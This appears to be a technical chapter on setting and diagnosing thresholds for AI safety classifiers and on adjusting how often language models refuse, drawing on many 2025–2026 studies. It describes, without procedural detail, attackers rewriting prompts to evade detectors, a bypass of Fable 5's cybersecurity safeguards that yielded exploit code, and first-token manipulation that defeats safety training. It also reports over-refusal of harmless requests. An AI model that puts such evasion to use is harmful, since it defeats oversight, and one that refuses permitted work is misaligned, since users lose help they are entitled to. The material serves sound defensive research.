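Operators therefore need harmful cases from sources other than the detector, such as testers, user reports or other detectors. Recall measured on these cases applies only to the kinds of harm they include. The test set should exclude harmful cases the detector has already caught, because they would inflate its measured recall.

### Calibrating Constitutional Classifiers++

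Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several versions using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, aiming to refuse 0.1% of them. They calculated this rate over whole exchanges between a user and the model. The classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, and a single flag blocks the rest.

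Two of their systems have two stages, each with its own threshold. In the earlier system, a small classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal testing, which meant sending about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second threshold using harmless traffic, so that the larger classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone. An exchange that the first stage doesn't flag never reaches the second, so the first threshold has to be set for high recall, while the second can be set to limit false alarms.

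The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a *shadow deployment*, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the probe passed about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic to the next stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. These details come from the January 2026 preprint, and the 0.05% figure also appears in the version published at ICLR 2026.

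Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% refusal rate that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated their own version of the previous-generation system and found that it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. Much of the difference between 0.38% and 0.05% must therefore come from something other than the new design, perhaps where the thresholds were set or which traffic the classifiers saw.

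A refusal rate measured on public data may not carry over to a company's own traffic. In the preprint, the previous-generation system and a later single classifier were both calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Both systems refused less than intended, which is convenient for users, but a lower flag rate can also mean that the threshold is higher than necessary and misses more harm.

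Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the preprint defines it as the share of all queries refused, or 5 queries in 10,000. If 1 query in 10,000 was harmful and the system refused every harmful query, a fifth of the refusals were correct and the false-positive rate was about 0.04%.

### Thresholds fitted to the wrong mix of cases

A serious failure involved Baszta, a safety classifier for Polish text with separate scores for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) first fitted its thresholds on part of Gadzi Język, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, of which 505 (97.1%) concern crime and none are safe.

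The thresholds were chosen to maximize F1. On this benchmark, a classifier that labels every text as crime has perfect recall and 97.1% precision, so its F1 for crime is 98.5%. Because false alarms barely lowered F1, the crime threshold fell to 0.025. The fitting also divided the crime logits by 4.3, which raised the scores of typical safe texts to about 0.3. With both changes, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime.

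Górski and colleagues found the problem by testing on safe text, then refitted the thresholds and scaling on a more balanced dataset without retraining the model. The false-positive rate fell from 100% to 5.5%. However, the average F1 across the five categories on Gadzi Język also fell, from 0.700 to 0.496, so the earlier score had depended on unusable thresholds.

The new threshold also produces too many false alarms when harms are rare. If 1 in 10,000 messages is harmful, a 5.5% false-positive rate means about 550 false alarms for every harmful message. The balanced dataset contained only 1,741 safe texts, too few to guarantee a false-positive rate of 0.1% even if all of them had been used to set the threshold.

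The same benchmark is misleading about a correction to Bielik Guard, another Polish classifier. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) report in *Bielik Guard* that the first version was oversensitive to crime-related content and that they corrected the crime threshold in version 1.1. They compared both versions on 3,000 random user prompts, and people checked every prompt that a classifier had flagged. The counts for the smaller model follow from the reported rates.

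| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts flagged | 110 | 85 |
| Correct flags | 74 | 66 |
| False alarms | 36 | 19 |
| Precision on user prompts | 67% | 78% |
| Recall on Gadzi Język | 70% | 56% |

On real user prompts, the correction removed nearly half the false alarms and about a ninth of the correct detections. On Gadzi Język, it removed about a fifth of the correct detections, and the reduction in false alarms couldn't be measured because the benchmark has no safe prompts. An operator who looked only at the benchmark might have rejected a worthwhile change. Absolute recall on the user prompts is unknown because nobody checked the prompts that every classifier passed. With 19 false alarms in 3,000 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.4% to 1.0%.

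Wróbel and colleagues attribute the whole difference between the versions to the threshold correction, but a new threshold alone can't explain why ROC AUC on Gadzi Język fell from 0.974 to 0.959. Shifting the crime scores relative to the other categories could explain the drop if the AUC calculation pools all five categories. They trained both versions and don't explain how they made the correction, so a difference in training might also have contributed.

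Default thresholds can be unreliable on new traffic. Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged 9.3% of the same Polish user prompts, and the smallest Qwen3Guard model wrongly flagged 17.2%, even though people judged each model's flags by that model's own definition of harm.

A threshold can also fail when the operator follows the statistical procedure correctly. Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools and sometimes encounter planted instructions. Gao set the threshold using 100 units, each consisting of ten attempts at the same task, that included harmless attempts. The order-statistic rule guaranteed a false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On new tasks, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 units, or 18.7%. If the new tasks had resembled the old ones, the chance of a rate this high would have been about 0.2%, so the tasks almost certainly differed in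 a way that affected the scores.

The overall rate can also hide differences between groups. At a stricter threshold in the same experiment, a monitor that read only text raised two false alarms in 75 units. Both were in tasks involving the messaging service Slack, so the false-alarm rate for Slack units was 14%. Two cases are too few to draw a conclusion about Slack. With a larger sample, an operator could check the rate separately for each language, product or type of user.

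In another of Gao's experiments, only 23 harmless units were available, fewer than the 29 needed to guarantee even a 10% false-alarm rate. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Its measured false-positive rate was zero, which would be misleading if reported without recall.

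## Deciding whether to move the threshold or retrain

When a detector misses too many harmful messages or raises too many false alarms, the operator can move the threshold, refit the head or retrain the whole model. Moving the threshold takes minutes, while retraining can take weeks and may cause errors on messages the detector used to classify correctly, so it makes sense to rule out the other two options before retraining.

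### A three-step diagnosis

The operator needs fresh labeled cases of both classes and two targets, such as a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% and a recall of at least 80%. The diagnosis then goes as follows:

1. Score the fresh cases and check every possible threshold. If one meets both targets, move the threshold there.
2. If none does, freeze the encoder, refit the head on part of the fresh cases and check its thresholds on the rest. If one meets both targets, use the new head.
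3. If the refitted head fails too, look for the fault in the features or the labels.

Suppose a detector's scores follow two bell curves, one for harmless messages with a mean of 0 and one for harmful messages with a mean of 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 82%. Months later, recall has fallen to 46%. The table shows two possible causes.

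| Situation | False-positive rate at old threshold | Recall at old threshold | Threshold for 82% recall | False-positive rate there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0.1% | 82% | 3.09 | 0.1% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.002% | 46% | 2.09 | 0.1% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1 | 0.1% | 46% | 2.09 | 1.8% |

If all the scores have fallen, lowering the threshold fully repairs the detector. If only the scores for harmful inputs have fallen, lowering it enough to restore recall produces 18 times as many false alarms, so no threshold meets both the recall and false-alarm targets. An operator who measures only recall can't tell these cases apart.

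Refitting the head helps when the features still separate the classes but the old head weights them badly, as with a probe that relies too much on mentions of hacking tools. For a guard model that outputs text, the operator can fit a linear classifier to its final activations. A new head can fail because it was trained on too few examples. If recall is still rising as the operator adds more, the failure doesn't yet show that the encoder is at fault.

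Two reviewers can help tell bad labels from bad features by independently relabeling the detector's errors without seeing its scores. If they often disagree with each other or with the original labels, the policy or the labeling needs work, and a retrained detector would learn from the same flawed labels. If they confirm the labels, the features are more likely the cause. The operator can then try another layer or a larger model, or retrain the encoder on more varied examples. Full fine-tuning may have degraded the features, as it did for rare image classes in the LIFT experiments.

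### Harmful requests in low-resource languages

Language models often answer harmful requests in Swahili or Khmer that they would refuse in English. This may be because they fail to detect the harm, or because they detect it and still don't refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested both explanations in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, using three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten languages that are common on the web, but only 43.9% in six that are rare there (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba).

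The team averaged each model's activations over harmful prompts in the ten common languages and subtracted the average over harmless ones. This gives a direction in the activations, and a prompt's position along it serves as a harmfulness score. The score had a ROC AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages they studied and was well above chance in all of them. But harmful prompts in the rare languages had lower scores, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

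Aziz and colleagues then kept the direction fixed and chose a new threshold for each rare language, using a few labeled prompts in that language. Moving the threshold often improved F1 on the test set, even with only one or two harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. Refitting the head by calculating a new direction from the same prompts usually worked less well.

These thresholds are too imprecise for a detector that must rarely raise false alarms, since guaranteeing a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless examples, not two. The test may also have been easy, because the harmful prompts came from three collections of dangerous requests, while the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and probably included few questions about weapons or hacking that could confuse the classifier.

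The harmful prompts in the main test were machine translations. Another test used harmful prompts from IndoSafety, which native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and related languages, but its harmless prompts were still translations from Alpaca. With one harmful and one harmless example for calibration, the best classifiers in this test had a balanced accuracy of 0.90 for Gemma, 0.89 for Qwen and 0.71 for Llama.

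Next, whenever a classifier labeled a prompt harmful, the team added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations to make it refuse. With 32 examples per class from each rare language, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The table groups the harmful prompts that the models still answered according to the cause of the failure.

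| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Classifier found the harm, but the model still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen | 32.2% | 67.8% |

Changing the threshold cannot fix the failures in the last column. For Qwen, the classifier correctly labeled 83.6% of the harmful Amharic prompts, but the model still answered most of the correctly labeled ones. An operator should therefore check that a flag leads to the intended action before starting the three-step diagnosis.

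Aziz and colleagues expect that adjusting the threshold would fix most of Gemma's remaining failures. This may be optimistic, because they had already calibrated the threshold on 64 examples. The harmful prompts that the models still answered and the harmless prompts that they started refusing both tended to be near the classifier's boundary. Lowering the threshold would probably catch more of the harmful prompts, but it would also make the models refuse more harmless ones.

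### Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that pass certain requests to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. The *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 could probably speed up expert teams trying to develop new biological weapons. To launch sooner, Anthropic prioritized coverage and resistance to attack over precision. It announced at launch that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back.

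Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the approach a *safety margin*. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says it can adjust the margin's size, which makes the margin similar in effect to a low threshold.

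A wide margin can be reasonable when a miss could be catastrophic and a false alarm does little harm. Falling back to another capable model harms the user less than refusing, since the user still gets an answer. Under the cost formula, less harmful false alarms justify a lower threshold.

But the classifier raised many false alarms. Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. In broader tests by another company, Artificial Analysis, about 8% of tasks triggered a fallback, and most of those were science questions. Anthropic put the share of all sessions with a fallback below 5%, counting all the new safeguards. Most people don't ask about biology, so the overall share didn't show how strict the classifier was for those who did.

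In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. The table below lists what changed and what Anthropic measured separately.

| Part of the system | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Policy | Rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts |
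| Training data | Made new data based on those rules |
| Classifier | Retrained it |
| Threshold | Did not mention a separate change |
| Fallbacks | About 85% fewer related to biology |
| Recall | Gave no figure, only that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research |

The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, including correct ones, so it is not a false-positive rate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, instead describes the change as 85% fewer triggers on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The new classifier could score very differently on these two measures. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September but doesn't give the rates.

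Without recall, we can't tell how much the classifier's ranking improved. Suppose the launch version flagged 90% of harmless biology requests, and the company only raised the threshold until it flagged 13.5%, which matches the reported 85% reduction. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, with averages 4 standard deviations apart, recall falls from nearly 100% to 99.8%. If the averages are 2 standard deviations apart, it falls to 82%. A retrained classifier that catches more harm than the old one could also produce the same reduction.

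Still, a new threshold alone would probably not have been enough. Anthropic wanted to allow questions about lab results while continuing to block virology and toxicology. Training a classifier to block almost all biology does little to teach it to score virology and toxicology higher than lab results. The labels no longer matched the decisions Anthropic wanted, so retraining on new labels was sensible. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but has not published a comparison with the old classifier at a higher threshold.

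A policy change can also reduce flags without making a classifier more accurate. Anthropic attributes part of a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives to a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Requests for this work used to be flagged correctly but now count as harmless. To separate the effect of the policy from any improvement in the classifier, an evaluator would label one fixed set of requests under the new policy, then compare the recall of the old and new classifiers at the same false-positive rate.

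Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the company kept the same biology safeguards as for Fable 5. It includes a section on how well the cybersecurity safeguards cover harmful requests, but no equivalent for the biology classifier. Anthropic may have security reasons not to publish a detailed list of misses, but a single recall figure would probably help attackers very little.

### Estimating a new base rate without labels

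Sometimes harmful messages look the same as before but become more common. An operator who set the threshold to cap the false-positive rate can leave it alone, but one who set it by weighing missed harmful messages against false alarms has to move it. If the share of harmful messages rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the prior-correction formula adds 2.3 to the logit of every message, so a message that had a 1% chance of being harmful now has a 9.2% chance.

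The operator can estimate the new base rate from unlabeled traffic. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the detector's known error rates. If the detector has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of traffic that it flags is *q* = *rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*), so the base rate is

*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector flags 0.109% of traffic when 1 message in 10,000 is harmful and 0.195% when 1 in 1,000 is. A flag rate of 0.195% therefore implies the higher base rate. With more classes, the same method uses the detector's confusion matrix, which records how often it assigns each label to each class. Lipton and colleagues prove that the method works even if the detector is biased or poorly calibrated, as long as this matrix is invertible. With two classes, this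 means that recall and the false-positive rate must differ.

An older method comes from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. As Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, they were trying to map land cover by classifying the pixels of remote-sensing images. Their method alternates between two steps:

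1. Correct each case's probability for the current estimate of the base rate, starting with the rate in the training data.
2. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, then repeat until it stops changing.

Suppose the detector in the example reports only whether it flags a message, and the true base rate has risen to 10 in 10,000. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the successive estimates are 1.7, 2.9, 4.3 and 5.9 per 10,000, and they settle at 10. When a detector reports a full range of probabilities, this method can use more information than a flag rate, but those probabilities must be well calibrated for the old base rate.

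When harmful messages are rare, both methods are very sensitive to changes in harmless traffic. Suppose students ask more biology questions before exams, and the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.12%. The share of harmful messages is still 1 in 10,000, but Lipton and colleagues' formula gives 3.1 in 10,000. Even if traffic doesn't change, a false-positive rate estimated from 100 false alarms among 100,000 harmless test messages is uncertain by about 0.02 percentage points. The formula can therefore detect a tenfold rise in the share of harmful messages, but it can't reliably detect a doubling.

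Reading a few hundred flagged messages gives a much better estimate of the share of traffic that is harmful. The operator multiplies the flag rate by the share of flagged messages that are harmful, then divides by recall. In the exam example, the detector flags 0.129% of traffic and 7.3% of the flags are correct, so dividing by recall gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. This method requires labels, but reviewers may already be reading these messages.

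### When attackers change what harmful messages look like

All these estimates assume that harmful messages get the same scores as before. Lipton and colleagues had medical diagnosis in mind, where a disease causes symptoms. During an epidemic, more people have the disease, but each patient's symptoms may stay the same. Attackers, however, can see which messages the system blocks and rewrite them, so the scores of harmful messages may change.

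Suppose the base rate stays at 1 in 10,000, but every attacker adopts a new jailbreak that cuts recall from 95% to 5%. The flag rate falls from 0.109% to 0.100%, and the formula gives a base rate of about 1 in 190,000. Reading the flagged messages gives almost the same wrong answer, because it also relies on the old recall. An operator who sets the threshold by weighing misses against false alarms would conclude that attacks have become rarer and raise the threshold by 3 on the logit scale, which would make the detector miss even more of them.

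The estimate can also be far too low when attacks increase. If the old attacks continue at 1 in 10,000 and the new jailbreak adds 9 in 10,000, the formula gives 1.5 in 10,000 when the true rate is 10 in 10,000.

Estimating the base rate at several cut-offs can reveal some of these changes. If only the number of harmful messages has changed, the estimates should roughly agree. If they don't, the scores within at least one class have changed as well. But no method that uses only the scores can detect an attack whose messages score just like ordinary harmless ones.

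*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption slightly. It treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and estimates from unlabeled data how common each subclass has become. For a harm detector, this might help if attackers move from one familiar jailbreak to another. It wouldn't help with a new jailbreak, because the method assumes that only the shares of existing subclasses change.

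Operators therefore need labeled examples of new attacks. They can run the three-step diagnosis on these examples separately, since a new attack may be too small a part of the test set to affect overall recall. If a lower threshold catches the attack within the false-positive limit, it can be an immediate fix. If not, operators may still accept extra false alarms while retraining.

Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its cybersecurity safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, since much weaker models could do the same, but responded in June 2026 by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

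Anthropic did not say how many more, or whether it had first tried lowering the old classifier's threshold, which would also have blocked more attacks and raised more false alarms. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and attackers who find it blocked will try others.

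## Adjusting how often a language model refuses

When a language model produces refusals itself, without an external classifier, its probability of refusing is the total probability of all replies that amount to a refusal, because the model has no separate head for refusal.

The share of refusals in the fine-tuning data acts as the base rate. If 5% of the training replies are refusals, a model that learned nothing from the requests would refuse 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, raising the share to 20% should add about 1.6 to the log-odds of refusing any request, harmful or not. As with classifiers, it may also change which features the model learns.

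The first token of a reply can provide a rough score for whether the model is refusing. *Steering to Say No* (2026) compares the probability that this token is a word such as "Sorry" or "I" with the probability of all other tokens. But "I" can also begin "I can help with that", and *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out that people have to list the refusal words by hand. The decisive word may also come later. In ten refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined, "sorry" was the third token, and the word that began the actual refusal, such as "cannot", was the seventh. A guard model avoids this last problem because its output begins with its verdict.

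### Refusal tokens

Jain and colleagues make the language model begin with a verdict too. Their method has four steps:

1. Add two tokens to the vocabulary, one for refusing and one for responding.
2. Put the matching token at the start of each reply in the fine-tuning data, then fine-tune the model.
3. When a request arrives, read the probability of the refusal token before the model writes anything.
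4. If the probability is above the chosen threshold, start the reply with the refusal token. Otherwise, start it with the response token.

One pass over each test request gives all the scores needed to compare thresholds, so the model doesn't have to generate new replies for each one. An operator can choose the threshold with the best F1, or one that keeps refusals of harmless requests within a set limit.

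Jain and colleagues found that the token improved F1 even before they tuned the threshold. This could mean that the model learned to tell the requests apart better, or that its default refusal rate happened to move closer to the best one.

An operator can also add a constant, called a *logit bias*, to the refusal token's logit. Adding 2 multiplies the odds of refusal by e², or about 7.4. The table shows the effect of adding or subtracting 2.

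| Original probability of refusal | After adding 2 | After subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 45% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 55% |

The effect depends on how the system picks the first token. If it draws the token at random, a request with a 45% chance of refusal gets an answer 55% of the time, and someone who sends it five times has a 98% chance of at least one answer. If the system always takes the more probable token, a bias of 2 makes it refuse every request whose original refusal probability was above 11.9%, however often the user tries. Always taking the more probable token is therefore safer for harmful requests than drawing at random.

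Jain and colleagues also used a different token for each category of refusal, so the operator can make the model stricter about one category, such as weapons, without making it stricter about the others. Suppose a request has a 10% probability for the weapons token, 5% for the other refusal tokens combined and 85% for the response token. Adding 2 to the weapons logit raises the weapons token to 45% and lowers the other refusal tokens to 3% and the response token to 52%.

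### Later methods

*From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, a 2026 follow-up, started from a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned with category tokens. It found a separate direction in the model's activations for each category and steered the model by adding these directions to the activations during text generation.

In ordinary models, the categories may be harder to control separately. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering along any refusal-related direction had much the same effect, making the model refuse more often in general. Training with category tokens may create the separation that the follow-up found, but the two studies don't test this on the same model.

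Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, leave the language model unchanged and correct its refusals afterwards. Fixed rules handle the clear cases. For the rest, a linear probe reads the model's activations at the end of the request and gives a refusal score, which the team calibrates separately for each model. There are two thresholds:

- If the model has answered and the score is above the refusal threshold, RISA replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.
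- If the model has refused and the score is below the allow threshold, RISA asks it to write another reply.
- In all other cases, the original reply stands.

Chang and colleagues point out that replacing an answer with a refusal is more reliable than replacing a refusal with an answer. The system can always substitute a refusal, but it can't force a model that keeps refusing to write a useful answer. Lowering the refusal rate by adjusting the threshold therefore works only if the model can still write one and does so when prompted again.

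### Varying the number of safety examples

Without a score to adjust, a developer has to change the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on how much safety data to use. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the combined data. Most of the replies in the safety examples were refusals.

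They found that 500 to 1,000 examples were enough to make the models' replies much less harmful. But with 2,000, LLaMA 7B was too cautious in answering more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". The questions came from an early version of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024), a test suite that now has 250 safe prompts.

Going from 100 to 2,000 safety examples multiplies the odds of a safety reply in the training data by 20, which should add about 3 to the logit. This shift would make the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. But Bianchi and colleagues also suspected that the training data had too few harmless requests that looked dangerous, which would leave the model unable to tell them from harmful ones.

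Later studies found a similar trade-off. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), each additional batch of safety examples improved safety less, while refusals of harmless prompts kept rising. *DataRx* found that a few examples from one dataset, Aegis, greatly reduced the success rate of attacks, but adding more sometimes raised it again. *DataRx* suggests that the model overfitted to the kinds of risk in those examples.

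Developers don't agree on the right mix of training examples. *FalseReject* (2025) uses one safety example for every nine general ones. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses equal numbers of requests to refuse and requests to answer. It trains only a few artificial tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Placing these tokens before a request turns on a rule such as "refuse questions about betting".

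Peng and colleagues found that using more than one harmless example per refusal barely reduced unnecessary refusals. If the proportions acted only as a base rate, adding harmless examples should have kept reducing refusals. Training the controlled model to match the original model's token-by-token predictions on harmless requests helped more. This gives the model much more information than another example labeled "answer".

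*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned only on harmful requests, all paired with refusals. The model refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions and 61.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. If its base rate of refusal were the 100% in the fine-tuning data, Bayes' rule would predict that it refuses everything. But fine-tuning starts from a model that can already answer requests, so the fine-tuning data only partly determines the effective base rate.

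### The same share with different wording

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether the wording of refusals matters as well as their share, by rewriting the same safety replies in several ways. Some contained only a refusal sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Others contained only the reason, such as the danger of blowing up a house, and others contained both.

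They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, then tried larger safety sets. The table shows how many harmless but dangerous-sounding requests Llama-3.1-8B answered. In all 12 cases, the model answered at most 6% of the requests in each of two test sets of harmful requests.

| Safety examples | Refusal sentence only | Sentence and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
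| 256 | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 71% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 36% | 67% |
| 2,048 | 18% | 34% | 66% |

With refusal sentences alone, adding safety examples led to more refusals, as one would expect from a higher base rate. With reasons alone, using eight times as many examples made almost no difference for Llama, but the other three models answered 9 to 15 percentage points fewer harmless requests. Those three still answered more than with either of the other formats.

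The reasons-only models might just have a higher threshold for refusing. The two harmful test sets can't rule this out, because almost all the models refused nearly everything in them. Four harder sets, which include jailbreaks, are more informative. On average, Llama answered 20% of those harmful requests after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on both parts, and Mistral answered 15% and 16%. A threshold shift large enough to explain the extra harmless answers should have raised these rates too, so the wording probably made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

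The scoring may exaggerate the gain. Kim and Kim count a reply to a harmless request as a refusal if it includes any disclaimer, even when it goes on to answer. A model that has never been trained to apologize will probably include fewer disclaimers.

Another experiment suggests that a repeated opening is part of the problem. Llama answered 45% of the harmless requests instead of 65% when the reasons-only replies began with "Thank you for asking!", even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusal. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised that rate from 40% to 55%. A fixed opening may make it easy for the model to associate a few alarming words with one type of reply.

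They also added the refusal sentence only to training replies about one keyword, such as "shoot". Llama then answered 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", down from 88%, while its answer rate for most other groups changed less. The same happened with the other four keywords, although each had only 50 test requests. A constant offset can't fix this, just as it can't fix the probe that relies on mentions of hacking tools.

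A refusal token is also a fixed opening, so it could strengthen the same associations. Jain and colleagues' higher F1 suggests the token helped overall, but neither study compared refusal tokens with training on reasons alone.

The choice of harmless training examples also affects how often a model refuses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the phrases in harmful training requests that set off refusals, then uses them in harmless examples. Models trained on these examples refused far fewer harmless requests than models trained on Alpaca. Alpaca contains ordinary questions, which the model could already tell from harmful ones. To learn that "kill" is harmless in a question about computer processes, the model needs examples that use the word that way.

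### Probabilities after reinforcement learning

The offset from Bayes' rule needs calibrated probabilities, and reinforcement learning does little to train a model to produce them. In ordinary fine-tuning, if 30% of the training replies to a given kind of request are refusals, the loss is lowest when the model refuses 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning instead favors always choosing the response with the higher average reward. Suppose answering scores 1 point if the request is harmless and 0 if it is harmful, while refusing always scores 0.5. If the chance of harm is 30%, answering scores 0.7 on average, so the model does best by answering every time.

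Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With the standard penalty, the best log-odds of refusal in this example are

starting log-odds + (*p* − 0.5) / *β*

where *p* is the probability of harm and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the starting log-odds are 0 and *β* is 0.1, the model refuses a request with a 30% chance of harm 12% of the time. Riskier requests still have higher scores, so an operator could choose a threshold from held-out data.

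The order may be fragile for rare harms, however. In this example, requests with a 0.1% and a 1% chance of harm get logits of −4.99 and −4.90, while their true log-odds are −6.9 and −4.6. The tenfold difference in risk changes the logit by only 0.09, so small errors in the model could reverse the order. Ranking by the refusal probability might then work worse at a strict threshold than fitting a probe to the activations.

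### Whether the model changes its mind

A threshold on the first token works only if the rest of the reply follows from that token. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they reply. A linear probe on the activations at the first thinking token predicted whether the final reply would be a refusal, with a ROC AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. The token itself predicted almost nothing, so a threshold on its score would not work for these models, but a threshold on the probe's output could.

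To test whether the decision to refuse changed later in the thinking, Ri and colleagues stopped the models partway and sampled several replies from the same point. After the first 20% of the thinking, the replies nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Many passages that seemed to weigh both sides came after the outcome was settled.

Turning thinking on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of the prompts in any group. Three of the models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, became less willing to answer either, which looks like a threshold shift. Existing methods for making thinking safer also mostly increased refusals of both kinds of request.

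These results support treating refusal as an early decision with a usable score. But the probe predicts what the model will do, which is not always what it should do. If the model confidently answers a harmful request, its refusal score will be low, and a threshold strict enough to catch that request will block many harmless ones. Attackers can also exploit early decisions. Ri and colleagues cite research showing that manipulating the first few tokens of a reply can bypass safety training, and someone who can choose the first token could make the model respond.

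### Safe partial answers

A reply can also help with part of a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. In one example, a user asks for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered a neutrally worded version in full but refused a more suspicious one that asked for the same information. Given the neutral version, GPT-5 withheld the specifications but explained which standards to follow and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

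Yuan and colleagues trained the model to choose between a full answer, a safe partial one and a refusal that suggests alternatives. The reward during reinforcement learning is

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the general explanation is best. No threshold between answering in full and refusing would produce it.

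They compared this training with refusal training on two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new training made replies to dual-use requests safer, kept safety about the same for clearly benign and clearly malicious ones, and made the safe replies more helpful. A stricter refusal threshold might also have made the dual-use replies safer, but only by refusing more requests.

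A threshold can still decide which requests get a full answer, while the style of the other replies is set separately. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by keeping the model's refusal boundary but steering its refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives. However, partial answers make errors harder to count. Kim and Kim count a disclaimer followed by a full answer as a refusal if the request is harmless, but as an answer if it is harmful.

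### What researchers have tested on refusals

The table compares the main predictions of the decoupling view, which treats features and thresholds separately, with the evidence from these studies.

| Prediction | Evidence from refusals |
|---|---|
| Operators can change the refusal rate without retraining | Refusal tokens and steering both do this |
| A larger share of refusals in training raises refusals of harmful and harmless requests | Usually true, but attacks sometimes succeeded more often in *DataRx*, and Llama barely changed when trained on reasons alone |
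| A larger share leaves the ranking of requests unchanged | No direct test, because the studies compare each share at a single refusal rate |
| An offset added after training can undo a change in the share | No test |
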